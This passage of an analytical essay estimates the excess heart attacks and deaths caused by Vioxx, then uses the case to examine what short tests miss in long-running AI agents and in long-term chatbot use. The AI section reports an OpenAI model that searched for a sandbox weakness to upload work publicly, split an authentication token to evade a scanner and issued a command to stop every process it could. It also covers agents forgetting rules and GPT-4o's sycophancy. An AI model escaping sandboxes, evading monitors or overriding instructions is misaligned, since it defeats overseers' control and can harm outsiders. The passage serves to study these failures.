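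Graham's estimate also applies a ratio from healthier trial patients to a rate from sicker ordinary ones, which assumes that the drug multiplies everyone's risk by the same amount. If the drug instead added the same number of heart attacks per 1,000 people regardless of their health, the differences in VIGOR and APPROVe would give about 33,000 extra cases nationally. The pooled trials favour Graham's assumption. The Collaboration found similar ratios in people at low, intermediate and high risk, though it had little power to detect a difference and few patients with existing artery disease.

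The next table changes one part of the calculation at a time. Unless a row lists a different value, prescriptions last 25 days and the background rate ranges from 7.9 to 12.4.

| Change | Ratio, high dose | Ratio, ordinary dose | Excess US cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions of 30 days | 5 | 2 | 106,000 to 166,000 |
| None | 5 | 2 | 88,000 to 138,000 |
| Naproxen's effect removed | 4.2 | 2 | 80,000 to 126,000 |
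| Kaiser ratios against celecoxib | 3.58 | 1.47 | 49,000 to 76,000 |
| Pooled coronary ratio for COX-2 inhibitors | 1.76 | 1.76 | 44,000 to 69,000 |
| Kaiser ratios against past NSAID use | 3.00 | 1.23 | 31,000 to 49,000 |
| APPROVe's placebo rate | 5 | 2 | 30,000 |
| Cardiovascular ratio of 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 15,000 to 24,000 |

The lowest estimate in the table is probably too low, because it uses one ratio for both doses and mixes heart attacks with other illnesses that rofecoxib may affect less. The highest two use trial ratios that don't apply well to people who took the drug briefly or irregularly. A total between 30,000 and 80,000 seems most likely, but both ends of that range are rough.

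None of these totals includes heart failure, and only the lowest row includes strokes. Hospital admissions for heart failure were 2.28 times as common on COX-2 inhibitors as on placebo in the pooled trials. The totals also cover only the United States, although people in many other countries took the drug.

### Earlier estimates

Graham had made a much lower estimate a few months earlier. In an internal FDA memo dated 30 September 2004, the day of the withdrawal, he reported relative risks of 3.7 and 1.5 compared with celecoxib, according to extracts in *Drug Recalls*. From these risks and 92.8 million prescriptions between 1999 and 2003, he estimated 27,785 excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths.

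Graham's estimates of 28,000 and 88,000 differ because he used different inputs. The memo, which gave the smaller estimate, covered fewer prescriptions and used lower ratios. It must also have used a lower background rate. If its prescriptions had the same length and the same share at the high dose as those in the larger estimate, that rate was about 4.9 per 1,000 person-years. Graham told the Senate that the smaller estimate was extremely conservative and that the trial ratios gave a more realistic one, partly because the FDA always said that randomised trials provide the best data. This was a fair reply to colleagues who had dismissed his observational study. But a trial can measure risk very well in its own patients and still predict it poorly for people who take the drug differently.

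*Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) gives a larger estimate of 160,000 extra heart attacks and strokes, based on applying the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in APPROVe to 10 million users. Those 16 events built up over an average of 2.4 years of treatment. Ten million people taking rofecoxib for that long would have used about 24 million person-years of it, more than three times what American pharmacies dispensed. Topol presented the figure as a potential risk and wrote more cautiously in the text of "tens of thousands" of patients.

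### What the pooled trials imply

The 2013 analysis allows a rough check without VIGOR's ratio or Graham's background rates. Its main outcome was major vascular events, meaning non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and deaths from vascular causes. Each year, these occurred in 1.15% of patients on COX-2 inhibitors and 0.82% of those on placebo, a relative risk of 1.37 (1.14 to 1.66). The relative risk for rofecoxib alone was 1.38 (1.07 to 1.80).

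The Collaboration expressed this as three extra events a year, one of them fatal, for every 1,000 people taking a COX-2 inhibitor. At that rate, there would have been about 22,000 extra events over 7.3 million person-years of use in the United States. High-risk patients would have 20 events per 1,000 a year without the drug and seven or eight more with it, two of them fatal. If every American user had been at high risk, there would have been 51,000 to 58,000 extra events.

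The real users were a mixture, so this method gives an estimate between 22,000 and 58,000, which overlaps with the lower half of the range from Graham's method. The estimate may be too low because the ratio for rofecoxib combines several doses, and because the trials generally did not record events more than a few weeks after patients stopped treatment.

All these figures compare rofecoxib with no drug, but most of the people who took it had painful joints and would probably have taken something else. In the pooled trials, diclofenac raised the risk of coronary events by about as much as COX-2 inhibitors did, and high-dose ibuprofen may have too. Rofecoxib was therefore hardly worse for the heart than diclofenac, but it was worse than naproxen or paracetamol. If Merck had never sold rofecoxib, the country would have avoided fewer heart attacks than the drug caused. How many fewer depends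 on what people would have taken instead, which nobody knows.

### From heart attacks to deaths

Graham's group wrote that "many" of the excess cases were fatal and cited a national estimate that heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, counted together, are fatal 44% of the time. In their own Kaiser study, 27% of the people who had one of these events died. Psaty put the figure for heart attacks at about 25%.

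| Share who die | Deaths if there were 88,000 to 140,000 cases | Deaths if there were 31,000 to 49,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 39,000 to 62,000 | 14,000 to 22,000 |
| 27% | 24,000 to 38,000 | 8,000 to 13,000 |

The Kaiser figure may be slightly low for the whole country, because the study left out people with cancer, kidney failure and other serious illnesses, and everyone in it had health insurance. But the pooled trials also suggest a share well below 44%. About one in three of the extra vascular events in those trials was fatal, or two in every seven or eight among high-risk patients. Applying the trials' rates of extra deaths to the person-years of American use gives about 7,000 extra deaths if users resembled the trial patients and 15,000 if all were at high risk.

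Rofecoxib may have caused deaths in APPROVe even though ten patients died in each group. Patients on rofecoxib had about 13 more heart attacks than the placebo rate would predict. If between 27% and 44% of those had been fatal, there would have been 13 to 15 deaths on rofecoxib instead of 10, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. In the pooled trials, which had far more deaths, deaths from any cause were 22% more common on COX-2 inhibitors than on placebo (4% to 44%), and vascular deaths were 58% more common.

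Popular accounts often give much higher death tolls. Graham testified that 30% to 40% of the people in his range of 88,000 to 139,000 "probably died". California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* turned this into "about 55,000" deaths, which is 40% of the top of the range. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FDA's Drug Safety System Fails to Protect Public* repeats it as "as many as 55,000". The arithmetic is correct, but it combines the highest number of cases with the highest death rate, and people who quote the figure later tend to drop the "as many as".

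Others confuse cases with deaths. VanZile, in *Inside the Vioxx Debacle*, writes that Graham implicated the drug in more than 100,000 deaths. ConsumerAffairs' *FDA Estimates Vioxx Caused 27,785 Deaths* explains in its text that the number includes heart attacks people survived. Graham may have added to the confusion by comparing the excess cases to two to four airliners falling from the sky every week for five years, since few people picture survivors when they hear about a plane crash. He did ask the senators to ignore the difference in death rates.

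### Which heart attacks were they?

Merck responded to the first estimate by saying there was "no reliable way to estimate the actual events". According to ConsumerAffairs, a spokesman added that heart attacks happen in the general population, so nobody could say rofecoxib had caused one just because the patient was taking it. That is true of individual patients, but it does not rule out estimating the total.

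In the APPROVe trial, 46 patients on rofecoxib had a thrombotic event. At the placebo group's rate, about 24 would have had one, so the best estimate is that the drug caused about 22 of the events. No examination could have identified which 22, because a clot that rofecoxib helped to grow looks like any other.

The relative risk does give a rough probability. Among people who have a heart attack while taking the drug, the excess share is:

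(relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

The excess share of heart attacks among people taking the drug is 80% at a relative risk of 5, 50% at 2, and 19% at 1.23. This share is only a starting point for estimating the chance that the drug caused one person's heart attack. The drug may have been much more dangerous for some patients than for others, which an average doesn't show. It may also have brought forward heart attacks that would have happened a year or two later. Over a long trial, such cases would add little to the excess, even though the drug had harmed each of those patients.

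This matters in court because an American plaintiff normally has to show that the drug more likely than not caused the injury. If the relative risk is above 2, more than half of the cases among people who took the drug are excess cases, and some courts have used a doubled risk as a threshold. In *Merck v. Garza* (2011), the Texas Supreme Court overturned the $32 million award to the family of the man who had taken rofecoxib for less than a month. The court required at least two sound studies showing more than a doubled risk in people whose dose and length of use resembled his, and the family did not have them.

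A rule like that produces odd results when applied to thousands of people. A drug with a relative risk of 1.9 causes 47% of its users' heart attacks, yet every plaintiff who relies on that figure alone loses. At 2.1, they could all win, although 48% would have had heart attacks anyway.

Claimants could receive money from the $4.85 billion settlement of November 2007 without proving that rofecoxib had caused their particular injury. They needed medical evidence of a heart attack, a sudden cardiac death or an ischaemic stroke, and had to show that the patient had received at least 30 tablets and had enough to be taking them within 14 days of the event. Administrators then awarded points based on the injury, the patient's age and length of use, and reduced them for other risk factors such as smoking. Many of the people paid would have had a heart attack without rofecoxib, but neither Merck nor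 the claimants' lawyers could have identified them.

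## What short tests of AI systems can miss about long runs

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task step by step, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some agents now work for days with little supervision, but most tests of them last minutes or hours. A developer who relies on short tests has the same problem Merck had before Vioxx was approved. If the risk of harm rises during a run, more short tests cannot make up for the lack of long ones.

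### Ten thousand short runs or ten long ones

Suppose a developer has 10,000 hours of testing time and wants to know how often an agent does something seriously wrong, such as deleting a customer's files without permission. The developer could do 10,000 runs of one hour each, or ten runs of 1,000 hours (about six weeks) each.

| Pattern of failure | Expected failures in 10,000 one-hour runs | Expected failures in ten 1,000-hour runs |
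|---|---|---|
| One per 5,000 hours throughout | 2 | 2 |
| None before hour 100, then one per 1,000 hours | 0 | 9 |

In the second pattern, each long run spends 900 hours past hour 100, so the ten runs together spend 9,000 hours at the higher rate. (This assumes that the runs continue after a failure. If each stopped at its first failure, about six of the ten would fail.)

The short runs would be falsely reassuring. By the rule of three, 10,000 hours without a failure suggest a rate below one per 3,300 hours, but the true rate after hour 100 is more than three times that. The total number of test hours therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many came late in a run.

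Long runs can also miss failures, because ten runs can cover only ten tasks. If one request in a hundred sets off a failure, ten long runs have a 90% chance of missing it, while 10,000 short runs would include about 100 such requests. A developer who doesn't know which pattern of failure to expect needs both kinds of test.

### Do agents fail more often as a task goes on?

The best-known data come from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the agent completes half the time.

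Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard explained METR's results fairly well. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate has a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

chance of completing a task of length *t* = 0.5^(*t* / 50% horizon)

If an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

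The formula also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. In METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were only a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizons. On short tasks, success rates fell faster than Ord's formula predicts, and on long tasks they fell more slowly, as they would if the hazard declined.

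In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Another researcher had fitted a formula that lets the hazard rise or fall, and a falling hazard fit best for every model. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If he is right, short tests exaggerate the danger of long runs, because an agent that gets through the first few hours is less likely to fail in the next few.

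The same result lowers the estimated length of tasks that an agent can complete with high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant hazard implies 99% success on tasks of about 14 minutes. If the hazard declines at the typical rate Ord reports, the 99% horizon is about 50 seconds. Ord calls such estimates "deeply uncertain" because another formula that fits the data equally well gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

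A falling failure rate does not show that any agent becomes more reliable as it works. The overall rate would also fall if half of all tasks were easy, with a constant 0.1 failures per hour, and half were hard, with a constant 1 per hour.

| Task length | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | All tasks completed | Prediction from the one-hour result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 64% |
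| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 45% | 0% | 22% | 3% |

The agent's hazard is constant within each task, yet its overall results at eight hours are much better than a single constant hazard would predict, because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. Something similar may explain why the placebo group's event rate fell in APPROVe.

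Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no success curve of the two usual shapes, however accurately measured, can rule out a rising hazard within each task.

Zhao's solution is to run the same task twice. In the table, the agent completes a one-hour task twice in a row 48% of the time (the average of 82% and 14%), exactly as often as it completes a two-hour task once. With a constant hazard, two separate hours are as risky as two consecutive ones. If the hazard rises, the second consecutive hour is more dangerous than a fresh first hour, so the agent should complete one-hour tasks twice more often than it completes two-hour tasks once. In general:

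chance of completing a task of length *t* twice = chance of completing one of length 2^(1/*k*) × *t* once

Here *k* is 1 if the hazard is constant, above 1 if it rises and below 1 if it falls.

When Zhao applied this to METR's published runs, no model's results clearly pointed to a falling hazard. Results for the five strongest models in METR's older release pointed to a rising one. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest models appeared to have a rising hazard when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks METR had timed people on, or only those whose length METR had estimated.

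Zhao's method also treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Long tasks may instead be harder from the first minute, and METR's data cannot distinguish that from an agent getting worse as it works. The preprint is good evidence against relying on the hazard to fall during a run, but only weak evidence that it rises.

### Tests that control the length

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by repeating one easy step. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model in this experiment had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

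To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, they did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length mattered too. Earlier mistakes did not reduce the accuracy of models that reasoned step by step before answering. One of these models, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

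Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave five models simple, repetitive problems, such as adding long numbers or replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. Accuracy stayed near perfect up to a length of between 7 and 344 steps, and then collapsed. A constant error rate did not fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task.

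This could be a rising hazard, or the models may have made more mistakes from the first letter of a long string, since the researchers compared short problems with long ones. Sinha's group has better evidence because it measured errors within a run. Both groups tested models from 2025. Hou and colleagues did not allow tools, and an agent that can write a short program would not need to replace the letters one by one.

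Averages can also hide a few disastrous runs. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business, and the record of a run can exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that suddenly go wrong and rarely recover. These collapses don't clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a developer could not prevent them just by monitoring memory use.

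Nobody has good data on how AI systems behave 100 hours into a run. In January, METR (2026) expanded its tests to 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or longer. If an agent completed all 31, its true failure rate on such tasks could still be nearly 10%. METR warns in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The results also may not apply to other kinds of work. In a separate note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

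### When an agent forgets a rule

An agent's task completion rate does not measure how much harm the agent does, so Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, counted how often agents completed a task while breaking a safety rule. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. After many ordinary exchanges about other things, the user asks the agent to continue tidying, and it starts deleting emails without approval.

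The researchers tested 103 such scenarios with short and long histories. In half of the tests they repeated the rule in the latest request. The table gives the share of runs in which GPT-5.5 completed the task and broke the rule.

| | Short history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| Rule repeated in the latest request | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Rule given only earlier | 1.0% | 12.4% |

Violations were 12 times as common when the history was long and the rule was not repeated. Neither condition alone increased violations. Four other large models broke the rule in 8.9% to 9.7% of runs under both conditions. A developer who tested only with short histories would have missed nearly all of these violations.

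Because the study compares the same task under the same rule, it is the clearest evidence here that length can cause unsafe behaviour. As a possible remedy, Shen and colleagues built a system that stores each rule, adds it to later requests when it applies, and checks actions before they take effect. With this system, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in their tests.

Shen and colleagues also show that long runs can be dangerous even if the hazard never rises. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each opportunity, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 opportunities. The total risk stays low only if the chance shrinks fast enough. If the chance halves each time, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the total risk never exceeds 2%.

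Some evidence suggests that the risk per turn does shrink as runs get longer. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes 180 scenarios in which an automated attacker tried to push an agent into unsafe behaviour. The attacker succeeded in 43.3% of them with a limit of four turns and in 49.4% with a limit of ten. If the risk per turn had stayed constant, the second figure would have been about 76%. The agents may have become harder to push, or some scenarios may have been nearly harmless at any length, like the easy tasks in the earlier example. The increase was larger in scenarios meant to test instability over long interactions, where the unsafe share rose from 62.9% to 80.0%.

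*Drift No More?* (2025) likewise found that the drift of models' answers from the original goal levelled off after a while, and that reminding the models of the goal reduced it. In *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), by contrast, conversations under hostile questioning broke down after a median of about four rounds if the model's answers had drifted a lot. Those with little drift typically lasted until the study's limit of about eight rounds, so we can't tell how much longer they would have lasted. A later survival analysis, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), estimates a separate hazard for each step, which is the right way to look for a change over time, but its runs end at step 20.

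### Forecasting failures that a test did not produce

Developers can get more information out of a small test when the problem is too few runs rather than runs that are too short. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that produced a safe answer in a test might produce a dangerous one once in a million attempts. The researchers estimate the probability of a dangerous answer for each test request, then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

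Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 requests has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests.

| Number of requests | Chance of a dangerous answer to the riskiest request |
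|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

A developer could learn from 1,000 safe answers that the model will probably be unsafe at a larger scale. The researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest requests in the test. They tried this on several Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and underestimated it 34% of the time. They are useful as a warning but not precise enough to certify a model as safe.

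The forecast depends on users making the same kinds of requests as the testers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that users may find new uses and that attackers will adapt. Merck's early trials had the same weakness, since their results might not apply to patients sicker than the participants.

The method also extrapolates to more requests, not to longer runs. In the example where failures begin after hour 100, every one-hour run has zero probability of failure, so there is no trend to extrapolate. A developer might get around this by starting tests from a saved record of an agent's first 100 hours and forecasting from many short continuations. That would work only if the saved record resembled the histories that real users create.

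### What OpenAI found in its own long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed. The failures occurred during limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The same model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

In one case OpenAI asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model for a public contest, and to post its results only on the company's Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then uploaded its work. Earlier models had given up when they met such barriers.

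In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when needed, so the scanner never detected the whole key. OpenAI's older controls checked one action at a time, so they could miss what a series of acceptable-looking actions would achieve together.

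The GitHub case shows why short tests fail. A ten-minute test would have ended before the model found the weakness. A long test of an earlier model would also have found nothing, because that model would have stopped trying. The case does not show that the hazard rises during a run, since the model might have looked for a way out at any point.

Other research supports OpenAI's emphasis on persistence. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks they could complete only by breaking a rule. Making the agents more persistent raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. Violations should be rarer in ordinary use, because real tasks usually have a permitted solution. But developers make agents persistent to help them finish long tasks.

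OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, which its models had done poorly. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

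OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That is encouraging, but the company does not say how many long runs took place in that time, so readers cannot calculate what failure rate the result rules out. OpenAI also judged the severity of its own model's failures, and it mentions no independent check like the blinded committees in APPROVe.

### Where the drug comparison fails

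Developers who can pay for the computing can run 1,000 copies of an AI system for 1,000 hours each and collect a million hours of data in six weeks. If failures began after hour 100 at a rate of one per 1,000 hours, they would expect to see about 900. Merck could not test a drug this way, because it had to wait three years to observe three years of treatment.

Software can also record everything an agent does, whereas a drug trial may lose track of patients who stop taking their tablets. Researchers can give the same agent two different histories and compare what happens, as Shen and colleagues did, but they can't observe the same patient over the same year both on rofecoxib and on a placebo.

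But a test on a thousand copies of one model covers less variety than a drug trial with a thousand patients. Patients differ in age, health and genes, while copies of a model share the same flaws. If the copies all do the same task, they also reveal little about other tasks. A flaw that a test misses could also affect every user at the same time.

Developers may also replace a model within months. Rofecoxib was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, so researchers could combine results from several years. Results from one AI model may not apply to the next, as OpenAI found when its new model kept trying where older ones had stopped. A failure that takes a year to appear might never be seen in a model that is on sale for six months, and the next model could have the same problem.

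A tablet has the same effect in a trial as at home, but an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently. If it is more careful during tests, extra test hours only give a more precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, not in use.

An agent's surroundings can also affect how it behaves. *Emergence World* (2026) describes simulated societies in which groups of agents interacted for long periods. Agents based on Claude broke no rules when they were among themselves, but broke rules in 0.04% of their actions when they lived with other models. For agents based on Gemini, the rate was 5.3% among themselves and 4.2% in mixed groups. These changes were small but went in opposite directions, so a developer could not predict them from tests of one model alone.

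AI systems can also harm outsiders before release. Any heart attacks the drug caused in Merck's trials happened to volunteers who had agreed to take an experimental drug. When OpenAI's model uploaded its work to GitHub, it affected other people without their consent. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and at least six later record entries credited it. The upload helped those contestants, but if it had contained private data or a working attack on other computers, closing it would have been too late.

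### Correcting faults after release

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can reveal every behaviour, so developers should release a model to a few users, watch it closely and fix problems before expanding access. This policy is reasonable because real users set tasks that testers would not think of and let agents run for as long as the work requires. A developer can also withdraw a faulty model from all its users at once, or change its safeguards within days. Merck could not change the molecule, so it could only change the label or stop selling the drug.

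OpenAI's account supports the policy, since the company found the failures while few people had access. Longer testing might have found some of them, but only if the testers had thought to give the model conflicting instructions and enough time to find a way out of the sandbox.

Faults can be corrected after release only if someone notices them, and both of OpenAI's were easy to recognise. The upload appeared on a public website, and in the other case the model wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was getting around the scanner. A rare form of liver failure among patients taking a drug would be similarly easy to recognise.

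Other faults would be harder to trace to the agent because, like heart attacks, they also happen without the suspected cause. Suppose 5% of software projects contain a serious security flaw anyway, and an agent raises that to 6%. Programmers who found a flaw would have no reason to blame the agent, since people often make such mistakes themselves. By the formula used for the drug trials, a developer would need about 940 flaws to detect the difference reliably, which means examining about 17,000 projects, half of them done without the agent. Examining only projects done with the agent would not reveal the increase, however many there were. And if attackers exploited the flaws only a year later, the developer might have replaced the agent by then.

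The policy also depends on users paying attention. Lee and colleagues found that violations stayed common when the user was silent, agreed with everything or told the agent they trusted it. When the user asked for the reasons behind each action before allowing the next, violations fell to about the level seen without the added persistence. Few people will keep up that questioning for days, since they use an agent to save work. Agents may therefore break rules most often when nobody is watching closely enough to report it.

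Monitoring software can do some of this watching, as OpenAI's now does, but it can only catch failures that appear in the record of what the agent did. That record may not show harm that builds up in users over months.

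## Effects on people who use AI systems for months

Someone who talks to a chatbot every day for months may become lonelier, more dependent on it or less able to work without it, and logs of the software's actions would not record the change. Many people who never use chatbots are also lonely, so a developer looking for this kind of harm has to detect an increase in a common problem that may take months to appear, much as Merck had to with heart attacks.

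### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update four days later. It had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with and please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) adds that it encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

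OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's maths, coding, conversation and personality, which generally gave good results. It had also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their behaviour with other users'. Such tests measure how often people give answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which of two answers they prefer and how much they use ChatGPT. The users who received the update seemed to like it.

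Some of the employees who tried the model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

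The training had made this mistake more likely. Developers train a model by scoring its answers, using what are called reward signals, so that it gives more answers like those that score well. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the update weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the model had been trained partly on users' approval, it is not surprising that users approved of it in the A/B test.

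OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback when it updated ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*. But a longer A/B test with the same measures could also have missed the model's flattery if users had gone on enjoying it, so the company needed a measure of harm as well as more time. OpenAI recognised the fault within three days of the full release, helped by users who posted strange examples online, but a small rise in loneliness would not have produced such posts.

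### Trials lasting two to six weeks

First impressions of a friendly chatbot fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", or inclined to joke, express feelings and talk about itself. They randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths of this adjustment, like doses of a drug.

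After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points. A developer who tested for only one day would have measured a gap nearly three times as large as the later one.

Participants grew more attached over the same four weeks. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions, although participants felt less and less understood. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access, so it is weak evidence that attachment built up steadily. The conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological and social health.

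OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked more closely at loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

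On average, participants ended the study slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every group used it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both. The study also first measured participants' dependence after a week of use, so it would have missed any change during that week.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. This finding got the most attention, but participants chose how long to talk, from an average of one minute a day to nearly 28, and someone who was becoming lonelier might have talked more. The randomised comparisons showed small differences. For example, people using either voice version were slightly less lonely than people using text. Even this result is hard to interpret, because the researchers adjusted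 for time spent, and the voice versions led people to spend more time.

The average participant used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, so the trial could show little about very heavy users. In a companion study of more than 40 million ChatGPT interactions, OpenAI found that emotional conversations were uncommon and made up a large share of use for only a small group of heavy voice users, according to Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT*. Serious harm to that group might barely change the average for all users.

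Another trial included a group that didn't use a chatbot, which Fang's study lacked. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that researchers assigned 296 first-year students to text another student, talk to a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot than after writing in a journal, so the chatbot would have looked better in a one-day test of mood. After two weeks, however, only those who had texted a person were less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% in the other two groups, according to Adevărul's *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*. One weakness of the trial is that the paired students had met briefly in person before it began, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out.

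Chatbots designed to improve mental health have done better. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial in which users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. In a six-week study, a wellness companion app improved college students' wellbeing compared with not having the app. Neither comparison separates the chatbot's effect from the effect of the hope that comes with receiving any treatment, as a comparison with a placebo group would.

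The newest trial took AI away instead of providing it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. This is a good way to study long exposure because the participants already use the product regularly. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely and spent more time with people in person. Most had used AI mainly for work, and some said they now asked other people for help instead.

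The effect was small, and the trial detected no change in general wellbeing. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* reports that 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the result exaggerates the benefit of stopping. The difference in loneliness had also grown two weeks after people went back to AI. That is odd if using AI makes people lonely, although their new social habits may have lasted.

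None of these trials had people use a chatbot for more than six weeks. In the longest study, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year but did not assign anyone to use a chatbot. Adevărul reports that people who talked to chatbots more felt lonelier in the following period, and that lonelier people were more likely to go back to chatbots. Both effects were small. Measuring people repeatedly helps show which change came first, but something else, such as a divorce, could cause both loneliness and chatbot use.

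### Psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts

The most serious fear is that chatbots push vulnerable people into a mental-health crisis. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users show signs of one. It covered psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, and mania, a state of extreme energy, grand ideas and little need for sleep. The table compares these estimates with figures for the general population from the World Health Organization and the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health.

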